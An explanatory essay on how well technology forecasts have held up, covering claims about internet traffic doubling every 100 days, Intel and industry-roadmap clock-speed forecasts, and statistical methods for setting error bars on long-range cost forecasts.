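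Traffic grows about 100-billion-fold in ten years if it doubles every 100 days, but 1,024-fold if it doubles every year. A forecaster who extended the 1995–1996 rate for only four years would have predicted about 13 million terabytes a month for 2000, several hundred times too much. Extending the earlier rate from 1994 would have given about 1,000 terabytes a month, too low by a factor of at least 19, because the 1995–1996 burst permanently raised the level of traffic even though growth then returned to its earlier rate.

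Odlyzko's traffic figures for the years after 1994 are rough because the US National Science Foundation, which had paid for the backbone and measured its traffic carefully, was replaced by private companies that rarely published data. In *Internet growth*, he uses "doubling each year" to mean growth of anywhere from 70% to 150% a year, which compounds to between 200-fold and 9,500-fold over ten years. RHK, a consulting firm, estimated growth of 200% a year, while J. P. Morgan and McKinsey, relying partly on Odlyzko's work, estimated about 100%.

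Even allowing for this uncertainty, traffic could not have doubled every 100 days. Odlyzko calculated that if it had doubled every three months for the six years after 1994, it would have been nearly 17 million times as high by late 2000. Even with a generous 500 million users worldwide, each would have had to use about 1.5 Mbit/s around the clock. Most had modems of 28 kbit/s at best, used them for less than an hour a day, and averaged about 5 kbit/s while connected.

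Odlyzko tested a related claim, that UUNET's own capacity grew eightfold every year, in the same way. The company said in 2001 that it had enough links of a certain type to circle the Earth ten times, or about 250,000 miles. Odlyzko applied the claimed growth rate backwards and found that UUNET would have had an eighth of a mile of these links at the end of 1994. He divided by eight once too often, because the dates are only six years apart, but the corrected figure is still less than one mile for a national network.

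The claim seems to have changed as people repeated it. In *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list for network operators, Odlyzko (2010) pointed out that UUNET's executives had mostly been talking about capacity, not traffic, and only about their own network. Others turned this into a growth rate for all internet traffic. CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, noted that there had been no real data since the government-funded backbone closed in 1995, so outsiders could not easily check the claim.

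### How the claim contributed to the telecom bubble

If demand was growing faster than companies could lay cables, any new cable would soon be full and profitable. In 2000 James Crowe, the head of the network company Level 3, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months, and cited this as proof that the US fibre supply could not meet demand over the next few years. Odlyzko thought the claim "surely helped inflate" the bubble in optical-network shares.

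Capacity was growing faster than traffic. From May 1996 to February 2001, traffic on the link between the United States and SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, grew about 20-fold (88% a year), while capacity grew about 100-fold (165% a year). The operators once tripled the congested link's capacity within a month, but traffic spurted only briefly because users needed time to find new uses for a faster connection.

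Companies also overlooked the difference between laying fibre and selling a service. Odlyzko lists the main mistakes behind the glut in *Implications for the Long Distance Network*. Most homes could not use the new capacity because their local connections were still slow. The equipment needed to use a fibre cost much more than the fibre itself, and demand was growing by only about 100% a year, even where nothing restricted it. Most of the long-distance fibre was unused, and many companies went bankrupt.

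Many engineers knew the claim was false. In 2010 Odlyzko asked network operators what they had believed at the time. According to his summary of the replies, newcomers at small companies often took the claim seriously because their own traffic was growing very fast, while veterans of large networks did not believe it but kept quiet. Some veterans did not want to criticise a colleague in front of outsiders. Others found the claim useful, because nobody examined an expansion plan too closely when people believed the internet was growing that fast.

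At Odlyzko's own company, AT&T, the internet division was telling customers that internet traffic grew tenfold a year, while researchers elsewhere in the company had published an estimate of twofold. Odlyzko met the division's managers in late 2000 and persuaded them that twofold was right. AT&T's own traffic was growing fourfold a year, so the company was gaining market share, not losing it. Many of the managers still seemed disappointed, partly because saying that AT&T was losing share had helped them get money from the company.

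### Traffic growth since 2000

Odlyzko's own outlook for the next decade was much more accurate, although he also expected too much growth. He thought technology could support a doubling of traffic every year until 2010, a 1,024-fold increase, and also considered a 100-fold increase. Cisco's historical figures show worldwide traffic rising 183-fold from 2000 to 2010, or 68% a year. That is between Odlyzko's two cases and about a sixth of the higher one, though the comparison isn't exact because his forecast was for the United States.

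He was less accurate in predicting the kind of traffic. He expected people to download video files and watch them later, because disk capacity was doubling every year and a high-end PC would probably have a terabyte by about 2005. Disk improvements slowed from 2003, and streaming became the usual way to watch video online.

Annual growth in internet traffic has fallen since the dot-com bubble, from 133% in 2001 to 48% in 2010 and 29% in 2014, according to Cisco. In 2015, Cisco said it did not expect growth to drop below 20% in the foreseeable future, and in the mid-2020s traffic was growing by roughly 20% a year. At that rate, it would increase about sixfold in ten years.

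## How ten-year forecasts for processors turned out

Chip makers have published forecasts of their own products since the 1980s, with numbers and dates that anyone can check. The forecasters knew the technology better than almost anyone else, and they had some control over the outcome because they decided what to build.

### Intel's forecasts of 1989 and 1996

In 1989 a group at Intel described the processor it expected to see in 2000. In 1996 Albert Yu, who ran Intel's microprocessor business, compared that forecast with the chips of the time and added a forecast for 2006. The figures below are from *The Future of Microprocessors* (Yu, 1996). MIPS stands for millions of instructions per second, and line width is the size of the smallest features on the chip.

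| | 1989 forecast for 1996 | Actual in 1996 | 1989 forecast for 2000 | 1996 forecast for 2000 | 1996 forecast for 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors (millions) | 8 | 6 | 50 | 40 | 350 |
| MIPS | 100 | 400 | 700 | 2,400 | 20,000 |
| Clock speed (MHz) | 150 | 200 | 250 | 900 | 4,000 |
| Line width (microns) | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Side of the chip (inches) | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

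Intel's new flagship in late 2000 was the Pentium 4, with 42 million transistors and a clock speed of 1.5 GHz. Its leading desktop processor in the summer of 2006, the Core 2 Extreme, had 291 million transistors and ran at 2.93 GHz. The next table shows each actual figure divided by its forecast, so a number above 1 means the forecast was too low.

| | Actual in 2000 | Divided by 1989 forecast | Divided by 1996 forecast | Actual in 2006 | Divided by 1996 forecast |
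|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors (millions) | 42 | 0.84 | 1.05 | 291 | 0.83 |
| MIPS | about 3,600 | 5.1 | 1.5 | about 27,000 | 1.4 |
| Clock speed (MHz) | 1,500 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 2,930 | 0.73 |

The MIPS figures are rough. They come from Dhrystone, a common speed test, and the one for 2000 is for a rival chip, AMD's 1.2 GHz Athlon. The comparison also depends on which chip is chosen. An Intel server processor from 2006, most of it on-chip memory, had 1.7 billion transistors, about five times Yu's forecast.

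The 1989 forecast was far too low on speed. Intel's newest processor that year, the 486, ran at 25 MHz, so the forecast of 250 MHz for 2000 implied growth of 23% a year. Clock speeds actually grew 45% a year. By 1996, Intel's best chip was already four times as fast in MIPS as the group had expected. Yu explained that the manufacturing forecasts had been accurate, but that designers had got more speed out of each generation than expected, with new circuits, more instructions per clock cycle and better compilers (the programs that translate software into a processor's instructions). In 1996 he raised the clock speed forecast for 2000 from 250 to 900 MHz, which was still too low by a factor of 1.7.

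The forecast for 2006 came much closer. The Core 2 Extreme's clock was 27% slower than Yu had predicted, and a late Pentium 4 still on sale that year ran at 3.8 GHz, within 5% of his figure. But clock speeds took a different path from the one he expected. A line between his forecasts for 2000 and 2006 gives about 1.5 GHz for 2002, and Intel was selling a chip twice that fast, at 3.06 GHz, by the end of that year. Speeds then barely rose through 2006. Yu's figures imply growth of 35% a year from 1996 to 2006. Another ten years at that rate would have given 80 GHz in 2016, when Intel's desktop chips reached about 4.4 GHz. Anyone who trusted the method because the 2006 forecast was close would have overestimated the 2016 speed by a factor of 18.

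Luck also helped the transistor forecast. Yu expected a square chip 1.4 inches on a side, or about 1,260 square millimetres, but Intel's Core 2 was 143 square millimetres. The chip was about a ninth of the expected size but held about seven times as many transistors per square millimetre as expected, so the two errors nearly cancelled out.

Yu's article contains inconsistencies that show how imprecise such forecasts can be. His table gives 900 MHz for 2000, while his text gives about 700 MHz. He first forecasts 350 million transistors on a 1.4-inch chip, then 400 million on a 1.7-inch chip in his conclusion.

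The 1989 forecast included a prediction that the processor of 2000 would contain several general-purpose processors working in parallel. In 1996 this looked wrong. Yu noted that designers had instead made a single processor handle more instructions at once, and he expected this to continue. By 2006 the prediction looked right, as Intel had begun selling chips with two cores in 2005. Each core of the Core 2 Extreme reached about 13,500 MIPS, so the chip passed Yu's 20,000 MIPS only with both cores combined.

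Intel's forecasts of demand were worse than its forecasts of technology. While designing the Pentium, the company expected to sell about three million in 1995, but it sold almost 60 million. It also underestimated the cost of its factories, which rose from $200 million for the 386 in 1986 to $2 billion for the Pentium Pro ten years later.

### The 10 GHz processor

In early 2002, little suggested that clock speeds were about to stop rising. Markoff (2002), in *The Increase In Chip Speed Is Accelerating, Not Slowing*, wrote in the *New York Times* that shrinking the transistor's gate had lately proved the most powerful tool for making chips faster. Later that month, according to the hardware review site AnandTech, Intel showed a Pentium 4 running at 4 GHz and said it had good reason to think the design could reach "the 10 GHz space". By the end of 2002, Intel had doubled the Pentium 4's speed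 in two years, a pace that would have brought it to 10 GHz in less than four more.

*Favorite Forecast Fallacies* (Semiconductor Engineering, 2014) recounts that in April 2002 Pat Gelsinger, Intel's chief technology officer, forecast that by 2010 processors would run at 30 GHz, have 10 billion transistors and execute a trillion instructions per second. Intel's fastest desktop chip of 2010 reached about 3.9 GHz, roughly an eighth of the forecast speed. Its largest server chip had 2.3 billion transistors, about a quarter of the forecast number, and a six-core desktop chip executed roughly 0.15 trillion instructions per second, about a seventh of the forecast rate.

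The clock speed he forecast was lower than simple extrapolation would have given. Speeds grew by 42% a year from the 25 MHz 486 of 1989 to the 2.4 GHz Pentium 4 of April 2002, and eight more years at that rate would give 40 GHz. Semiconductor Engineering puts the extrapolated figure at about 10 GHz, based on speeds doubling nearly every 18 months, but this is a mistake, because doubling at that rate from 2.4 GHz would give almost 100 GHz by 2010.

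Intel's demonstrations were weaker evidence than they looked. Shimpi (2002) reported in *Intel Developer Forum Spring 2002* that the 4 GHz chip needed liquid cooling and ran only a program that displayed the chip's frequency. In September Intel announced a new high of 4.7 GHz, but Shimpi (2002) reported in *Intel Developer Forum Fall 2002* that the chip ran reliably at 4.1 GHz under special cooling, and that testers then raised the speed until the system crashed at 4.684 GHz.

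Intel's managers were also hedging. At the September event, its president, Paul Otellini, said that other factors would eventually matter as much as clock speed (Fay, 2002, *Intel says there's more to like than speed*). He had made a similar point when he showed a Pentium 4 at 3.5 GHz, saying that future chips would have to use less power and do more work in parallel (Computerworld, *Intel previews 3.5 GHz Pentium 4*).

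By early 2004 Intel was describing 2005 to 2010 as an era of multi-core chips. It had expected Prescott, a new version of the Pentium 4, to reach 5 GHz, and its successors to come close to 10 GHz. After many revisions Prescott stopped at 3.8 GHz, where it gave off up to 115 watts of heat, 35% to 50% of it from leakage current. According to AnandTech's benchmark figures, the Pentium 4 improved by 108% on a standard test of whole-number arithmetic between 2000 and 2002, but by only 43% over the next two and a half years.

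### The industry roadmap

The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, or ITRS, was a 15-year plan that chip makers, their suppliers and researchers drew up together. They published a full edition every two years. Its early forecasts of clock speed did well. The 1999 edition predicted that processors would reach 2.1 GHz in 2001, and Design & Reuse (2001) reported that chip makers were achieving this on time.

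The forecasts in later editions of the roadmap were badly wrong. Kahng, a chip-design researcher who worked on the roadmap, presented the 2001 edition's figures (Kahng 2002). The other figures in the table come from the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2005 Edition Executive Summary* (ITRS 2005) and *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS 2007). All speeds are in gigahertz, and the last column includes the short bursts of extra speed that newer chips allow.

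| Year | 2001 edition | 2005 edition | 2007 edition | Fastest Intel desktop processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 11.5 | 15.1 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| 2016 | 28.8 | 39.7 | 9.2 | 4.4 |
| 2020 | | 73.1 | 12.4 | 5.3 |
| 2022 | | | 14.3 | 5.8 |

The 2005 edition raised the 2001 edition's clock speed forecast for 2016 by 38%, even though speeds had risen by only about a quarter since late 2002. In July 2005 Bob Doering of Texas Instruments, who represented the American industry on the roadmap committee, called the new proposal "significantly more aggressive" on several measures, according to *Chip Industry Entering New Era* (2005). The new edition's forecast for 2005 itself was 5.2 GHz, but Intel's fastest chip at the time ran at 3.8 GHz.

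The forecast came from a model of the transistor that did not account for how fast a whole chip could run without overheating. The roadmap's engineers assumed that a transistor's delay would fall by 14.7% a year and that, from 2007, a clock cycle would always last as long as 12 of the simplest logic gates take to switch in sequence. Clock speed would then rise by 1 / (1 − 0.147) − 1, or 17.2%, a year. Designers had previously gained extra speed by putting fewer gates in each cycle, and the model was cautious in assuming no further gains of this kind.

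In 2007 the working group on chip design cut its forecast for growth in clock speed from 17.2% to about 8% a year, explaining that growth had recently slowed and that a chip could use no more than about 200 watts. Over 15 years, the old rate would multiply speed by 10.8 and the new one by 3.2. The group also halved the starting point, lowering its figure for 2007 from 9.3 GHz to 4.7 GHz.

The reduced forecast was still too high. IBM sold a 4.7 GHz server chip in 2007, but the fastest Intel desktop chip of 2022 ran at 5.8 GHz, only 1.2 times as fast as IBM's chip and 1.5 times as fast as the 3.8 GHz Pentium 4. Intel's top clock speeds have risen by only about 2.4% a year since 2004. The 2007 edition recognised the break in the trend but forecast growth at about half the old rate. Its forecast was too high by a factor of about two after ten years and 2.5 after 15, while the 2005 edition's was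 too high by a factor of 14 after 15 years.

Other forecasts in the 2005 edition were much better. Half-pitch, which is half the distance between the centres of neighbouring wires, measures how finely manufacturers can print a chip. The forecast half-pitch for processors in 2015 was 25 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Intel's newest process that year achieved 26 on its most tightly spaced layer of wires and 35 on the lowest layer, the one used for the roadmap's figure. The error was at most a factor of 1.4, compared with more than seven for clock speed in the same year.

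The forecast for memory held for five years but not for 15. The roadmap assumed that the cost of a bit would halve every two years. With the 35% profit margin it also assumed, a gigabyte would have sold for about $45 in 2010 and $1.30 in 2020. The actual price in 2010 was about $30, so it had fallen faster than forecast. The decline then slowed, and a gigabyte still cost $3.30 in 2024.

### Whether experts should have known

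Engineers already knew about the physical problem. Dennard and his colleagues had pointed out the leakage in 1974. Yu wrote in 1996 that power was an area "crying out for breakthrough thinking" and that voltages had to fall far below 1 volt. In 1999, the year of Borkar's calculations, Fred Pollack, who directed Intel's microprocessor research, showed a chart that compared the heat from each square centimetre of a processor with that of a hot plate, a nuclear reactor, a rocket nozzle and the surface of the sun. Gelsinger, also at Intel, made his 30 GHz forecast three years later.

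But experts had given similar warnings about Moore's law for decades, and engineers had usually overcome the problem. According to Semiconductor Engineering, people were predicting as early as 1977 that optical lithography, which prints chips with light, was about to reach its limit. Chip makers were still using it in 2014. Around 2004, a widely shown chart suggested that yields, the share of chips that work, would keep falling with each new generation, but manufacturers later achieved good yields on chips with much smaller features.

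Experts also had partial solutions to leakage. In 2005 AnandTech expected new insulating materials to reduce leakage through the gate's insulation more than a hundredfold, and concluded that the problem would not stop progress. Intel introduced these materials in 2007, and transistors kept shrinking. The materials blocked current leaking through the gate, but they did not restore the old growth in clock speed because they did much less to reduce leakage through the channel.

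A forecaster in 1996 could therefore reasonably have expected clock speeds to keep rising for ten years, and Yu's figure was close. The 2005 roadmap is harder to defend, because its tables conflict with one another. They limit a high-performance chip to 198 watts from 2008 on, while clock speed rises 6.7-fold by 2020 and the voltage falls from 1.0 to 0.7 volts. Over the same 12 years, the number of transistors on a chip of fixed size grows 16-fold, and the capacitance of each should fall to about a quarter. Switching power would therefore grow by a factor of

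16 × 0.25 × 0.7² × 6.7 ≈ 13.

A chip that met all the forecasts would use about 2,600 watts, even without leakage, unless most of its transistors sat idle. The roadmap included both the power limit and the clock speeds, but did not reconcile them for another two years.

Part of the explanation is that the figures were targets as well as predictions. The foreword to the 2005 edition describes the document as a prediction of the industry's main trends over 15 years, but a few pages later ITRS calls it "not so much a forecasting exercise" as a way to show where research should focus to continue Moore's law. Zeitzoff, who worked on the roadmap's transistor forecasts, likewise explained that the projections assumed the industry would meet its main Moore's law targets. ITRS prints values in red if nobody knew how to manufacture them. It calls these values warnings and says it would be "a serious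 mistake" to treat every number as sure to happen.

An optimistic target can be sensible even when it is a poor forecast. Suppose a supplier must spend $100 million to be ready for a faster generation of chips, and would lose $1 billion in sales if the chips arrived and the supplier was not ready. Preparing is worthwhile whenever the chance that they arrive is above 10%. A roadmap written for such companies should therefore include developments that will probably not happen, and someone who reads it as a list of the most likely outcomes will expect too much.

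### How a shared roadmap can make its forecasts come true

To move to a new generation of chips, a chip maker needs lithography machines, chemicals, test equipment and design software from many other companies, all suited to the same feature size and ready at the same time. According to the ITRS, suppliers have to deliver trial versions of their tools two to three years before production begins. A supplier has no customers for a machine it develops too early, and loses customers to a competitor if it is late.

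A published schedule helps companies coordinate. If every company expects the next generation of chips in 2007, each has a reason to prepare for that date, and their preparation makes it achievable. The 2005 edition of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) had 1,288 contributors, of whom about half worked for chip makers and a fifth for equipment and materials suppliers. Many of the people who set the dates therefore worked for companies that had to meet them. The ITRS acknowledged that it was partly a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies used it to measure themselves against one another.

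Competition could even make the forecasts too cautious. A company that knows its rivals are aiming for a certain date has an incentive to get there first. According to Semiconductor Engineering, new generations tended to reach production sooner than the roadmap had scheduled. In the late 1990s, companies shortened the interval between generations from three years to between two and two and a half. The roadmap repeatedly forecast a return to three years, but the 2005 edition reported that the pace had picked up again.

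The half-pitch forecast may have done so much better than the one for clock speed because agreeing on a date helps only when the obstacle is coordination or money. The roadmap's schedule could help suppliers bring the machines for printing smaller features to market on time, but it could not keep a 73 GHz chip from overheating.

Even coordinated plans can fail if companies do not expect to profit from them. The 2005 International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors set 2012 as the year when factories would start using silicon wafers 450 millimetres across instead of 300, and said the date was meant to get people working on the change. The industry never made the switch. A larger wafer holds more chips, but by 2014 about 80% of the cost of processing a wafer came from tools that work through it area by area, so the saving would have been small.

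Moore's law held for so long partly because companies agreed to pay for the advances. Its record supports a forecast for the next ten years only if they keep investing on the same scale.

### Reviews of many forecasts

In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Richard Albright examined 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by the end of the century. About 80% of their forecasts on computers and communications were right, compared with fewer than half in other fields. Kahn and Wiener correctly expected pocket telephones, for example, but wrongly expected artificial moons that would light large areas at night. Albright attributed the difference to the long, steady improvement in the technologies behind computing.

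His result suggests that computing is easier to forecast than most technologies, but the test was lenient. Kahn and Wiener's forecasts had more than 30 years to come true, and many were vague enough for judges to disagree about whether they had. The forecasts also gave no quantities, and it is much easier to predict that people will own computers than to predict how fast those computers will be.

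Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues compared forecasts from many sources in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013). Forecasts over shorter periods were more accurate, as were those that used quantitative methods such as extending a trend. Experts were better at predicting what would happen than when. Forecasters were about as likely to expect a development too early as too late. Forecasts about computers again did better than most. People tend to use quantitative methods where good data and steady trends already exist, so the comparison of methods is not a controlled test. Many forecasts also needed interpretation before they could be scored.

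Luke Muehlhauser of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy found too little good evidence to say how accurate forecasts of ten years or more usually are (*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, 2019). Most of the forecasts he looked at were imprecise, few came with probabilities, and it was hard to tell how difficult each one had been to get right. Some forecasters also had aims other than accuracy, such as attracting attention or support.

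Intel's forecasts and the roadmap avoid the first of these problems because they give a number and a year, but they still lack probabilities. Yu predicted 4 GHz for 2006 without a range, so readers can't tell whether 2.93 GHz, or even 10 GHz, would have surprised him.

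## How wide the error bars on a ten-year forecast should be

One way to put a range around a forecast like Yu's is to measure how far simple extrapolations have missed in the past, across as many technologies as possible. Farmer and Lafond (2015) did this in *How predictable is technological progress?* for the costs of products from transistors to milk, and derived a formula for how quickly the errors grow.

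They use "Moore's law" broadly, for any cost that falls by a roughly constant percentage each year. In their data, the cost of transistors fell by about 39% a year, that of solar panels by about 10% and that of American milk by about 2%. Their simple forecasting rule starts from the latest cost and assumes it will keep changing at the average past rate.

### Why shocks accumulate

Farmer and Lafond work with the natural logarithm of cost, y. In their basic model, each year

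y (this year) = y (last year) + μ + n,

where μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and n is a random shock. The shocks follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of K. For transistors, μ is −0.50 and K is 0.24. The cost therefore falls by about 39% in a typical year, and by between 23% and 52% in about two years out of three.

This kind of process is called a random walk with drift. Each shock shifts the starting point for all later years. If a shortage leaves the price 30% above its expected level, the forecasts for every future year also rise by 30%.

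The more common approach is to fit a straight line through the logarithms of all past costs and treat each deviation from it as temporary. A price 30% above the line this year should then be back near the line next year. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) used this method in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* to forecast the cost of solar electricity from data up to 2009. Costs had recently risen because materials had become more expensive, so their forecast for the following year was well below the last observed cost.

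The two approaches also give different error bars. Suppose a forecaster knows the drift for transistors exactly, and the yearly deviations have a standard deviation of 0.24. With a fitted line, the 95% range extends a factor of 1.6 above and below the central forecast, whether for next year or ten years ahead. With a random walk, the factor is also 1.6 after one year but 4.4 after ten, because the deviations add up.

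Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods. Most of their series were too short for standard statistical tests to show directly which model was right.

### The error formula

A real forecaster has to estimate the drift from past data. With m yearly changes, the estimate is the total change in y divided by m, so it depends only on the first and last observations. Any error in this rate then enters the forecast again every year. For a forecast τ years ahead, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the error in y is K² × A, where

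A = τ + τ²/m.

The first term comes from future shocks, each of which adds K² to the variance. The second comes from the error in the estimated rate, which has a standard deviation of K/√m. Over τ years this grows to τK/√m, and squaring it gives K²τ²/m.

The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the record. For a ten-year forecast based on 37 yearly changes, A is 10 + 2.7. With only five changes it is 10 + 20, so most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the past rate precisely. More data can shrink only the second term, so even with an infinitely long record, the 95% range for the ten-year fall in the cost of transistors would run from about 34-fold to 660-fold.

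The forecaster also has to estimate K, and a short record may make the technology look steadier than it is. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by using Student's t-distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution when there are few data points. If K were known, the 95% range would extend 1.96 standard deviations either side of the central forecast. It extends 2.03 when K is estimated from 37 changes and 2.78 when K is estimated from five.

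### Testing the formula on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, which means making forecasts from past data as if later data were unknown, then scoring them. They began with 66 technologies, mostly from a database at the Santa Fe Institute, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. At every possible date they estimated the rate from the previous five yearly changes and forecast each later year, up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the estimated K so that they could combine errors from steady and erratic technologies.

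The errors grew over time much as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This is probably because the shocks are correlated, so an unusually good year tends to be followed by another. Some of this correlation may arise because many of the figures are yearly averages, and averaging makes neighbouring changes look related even if the underlying shocks are independent.

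Farmer and Lafond therefore let a share θ of each year's shock carry over into the next. With θ at 0.63, the predicted and actual errors agreed well for forecasts three to 20 years ahead. For forecasts one and two years ahead, the actual errors were larger than predicted, but still within the range expected by chance. The overall distribution of errors also passed their statistical tests.

They chose 0.63 to match the size of the errors, which partly explains the agreement. Still, a single value had to fit 20 different horizons, and no value was guaranteed to. When they measured θ for each technology and took a weighted average, they got 0.25, which was too low according to their tests. Short series give poor estimates of θ, so this average may be wrong. The value of 0.63 may also make up for other sources of error, such as changes in the underlying rate.

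Forecast errors shrank as the record lengthened from 4 to 16 past changes, roughly as the formula predicts if the rate of progress is stable. In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, costs tended to fall slightly less than predicted, although there were fewer data for these forecasts.

Faster-improving technologies were also less predictable. On average, K was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly fall in y, which accounts for 87% of the variation in K. If y falls by 0.1 a year, K is typically about 0.1, and if it falls by 0.5 a year, K is about 0.4. Farmer and Lafond knew of no prior reason to expect this. They suggest that investors may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that faster improvement amplifies fluctuations. Because K rises roughly in proportion to the rate of fall, predicting whether a cost will keep falling is about as easy for fast-improving technologies as for slow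 ones, but predicting how much it will fall is much harder for the fast ones.

### A ten-year forecast for transistors

The transistor series has 38 yearly observations and therefore 37 changes. At a drift of −0.50, y falls by 5 in ten years, so the median forecast is that the cost falls by a factor of e⁵, or 148. If the shocks are independent, the standard deviation of the error is

0.24 × √12.7 ≈ 0.86.

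Multiplying by 2.03 gives 1.73, and e^1.73 is about 5.7. The 95% range is therefore 148 / 5.7 to 148 × 5.7, or about 26-fold to 840-fold.

Correlation widens the range because good years cluster together, as do bad ones, and they cancel out less. For long records and distant forecasts, it multiplies A by about

(1 + θ)² / (1 + θ²),

according to Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*. At θ = 0.63 this is 1.9, which makes the standard deviation almost 40% larger. The table uses the full formula, which gives a slightly smaller increase over ten years. All rows assume the same drift and K.

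| Yearly changes observed | Correlation θ | Low end of 95% range | Median fall in cost | High end of 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 0 | 26-fold | 148-fold | 840-fold |
| 37 | 0.25 | 19-fold | 148-fold | 1,170-fold |
| 37 | 0.63 | 14-fold | 148-fold | 1,530-fold |
| 5 | 0 | 4-fold | 148-fold | 5,700-fold |
| 5 | 0.63 | 1.3-fold | 148-fold | 17,000-fold |

With 37 changes and the correlation that best matched the hindcasts, the top of the ten-year range is about 100 times the bottom. The number of transistors a dollar buys would grow by between 31% and 108% a year, with a median of 65%.

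Five changes are too few for a useful ten-year forecast, and some series on AI provide only about that many. With independent shocks, the range is 4-fold to 5,700-fold. The last row is only a rough guide, because the formula for correlated shocks is inaccurate with so few data. Farmer and Lafond used five changes in their main tests to get as many forecasts as possible, but they recommend using the longest record available.

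Transistors are also an unusually favourable case, because their K of 0.24 is well below the 0.4 typical of a technology improving at that speed. If K were 0.4, the range would be about 8-fold to 2,700-fold, assuming 37 changes and independent shocks.

The method also gives probabilities for particular outcomes. Farmer and Lafond applied it to solar panels, using 33 yearly changes, a drift of −0.10, a K of 0.15 and a θ of 0.63. Starting from the 2013 price of $0.82 per watt of capacity, the median forecast for 2030 is about $0.15, with a 95% range from $0.02 to $1.13. They estimated about a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013, even though the price had fallen more than 2,000-fold since 1956.

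### Wright's law and why it forecasts about equally well

In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of making aeroplanes depended on how many manufacturers had already built. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, the total number of units made so far, doubles. If x is cumulative production, then

cost = B × x^(−w),

where B and w are constants for each technology. For solar panels, Lafond and colleagues estimate w at 0.38, so each doubling of cumulative production lowers the cost by 23%. The usual explanation is that producers learn by doing.

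Nagy and colleagues compared Wright's law with Moore's law and four other formulas on 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was nearly as accurate. A formula by Goddard, in which cost depends only on the current year's production, did worse over short periods. Nordhaus's formula, which combined time with cumulative production, fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy's team left it out of the final comparison. When the record is short, an extra variable can make a formula fit the noise instead of the trend.

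Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. For all the laws, the square root of the error, measured in powers of ten, started at 0.16 to 0.19 and grew by about 0.025 a year. A typical forecast was therefore wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and almost 3 after 20. These errors are small compared with the transistor range because they are typical errors rather than 95% limits, and because most of the technologies improved much more slowly than transistors.

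The two laws perform similarly because production usually grows exponentially too. In 1979 Devendra Sahal pointed out that if cumulative production grows at a logarithmic rate g and cost falls at a rate r, then cost follows Wright's law with w = r/g. For solar panels, cumulative production grew by 0.318 a year and cost fell by 0.121, so w is 0.38, the same value that Lafond and colleagues estimated directly. As long as both trends hold, forecasts based on time and on production will be almost the same.

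Cumulative production also rises more smoothly than yearly production, since one bad year barely changes a total built up over decades. For primary aluminium, the standard deviation of yearly growth was 0.256 for yearly production and 0.040 for cumulative production. Cumulative production is therefore often a nearly straight line over time on a logarithmic chart, so knowing it adds little to knowing the date.

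Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison for 51 technologies, using random walks for both laws. Wright's law was only slightly better, mainly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts. It also had an unfair advantage, because they gave it the actual later production figures. A real forecaster would have to predict those too, which would add error. They concluded that if production keeps growing exponentially, Moore's law is simpler and almost as accurate.

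Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when the growth rate of production changes. If the growth rate of cumulative solar production doubled, Wright's law would predict an 11-fold fall in cost over ten years, while Moore's law would still predict a 3.4-fold fall. The data contain too few such changes to show which law would be right. They also don't show how much production lowers costs, because lower prices can raise production by making people buy more. Lafond and colleagues cite work by Funk and Magee, who found that technologies can improve greatly before anyone produces them commercially, which suggests that experience in production is not the only cause.

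Forecasters who use Wright's law must also decide whose production to count. In *The structure of technological learning*, Atouife and Jenkins (2026) studied machines that use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. Several designs compete, and trade barriers may separate producers in different regions. Plausible models gave widely different future costs, depending on whether all producers learn from one another or each group learns only from its own output. Atouife and Jenkins recommend testing any plan against several such models.

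*Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews a decade of this research at Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking. Researchers there have since forecast how widely people will use a technology, which could provide the production figures that Wright's law needs. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) tested S-curves on 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones. Their central forecasts were typically within a factor of two of the outcome, even when made decades ahead and when the technology had reached only 5% of its eventual use.

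This is much better than Wagenvoort's earlier simulations would suggest. In those simulations, curves fitted to such early data gave ceilings that were far too low. The difference probably arises because the real technologies had very similar S-curves, so the shape of completed curves helps to predict an unfinished one. But a sample of mature technologies leaves out those that stalled early. The ranges for individual technologies can also be wide. For solar power in 2050, Wagenvoort and colleagues give a 90% range of 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year, a factor of 16.

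### Selection and short records

The reliability of the error bars depends on which technologies were used to estimate them. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies because their costs had not clearly fallen, including crude oil, maize and nuclear power, whose cost rose. They chose which to drop using each technology's full record, including the years used to test their hindcasts. A forecaster at the time could not have known which trends would last. The published ranges therefore apply to technologies that keep improving over the whole record, and are probably too narrow or too optimistic for one that has only just begun to improve.

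Lafond and colleagues warn that their sample is also probably strongly biased, because they took their data from examples in the literature on falling costs. Chemicals make up a large share of it, and many of those series end by 1972, when the Boston Consulting Group published them in a book.

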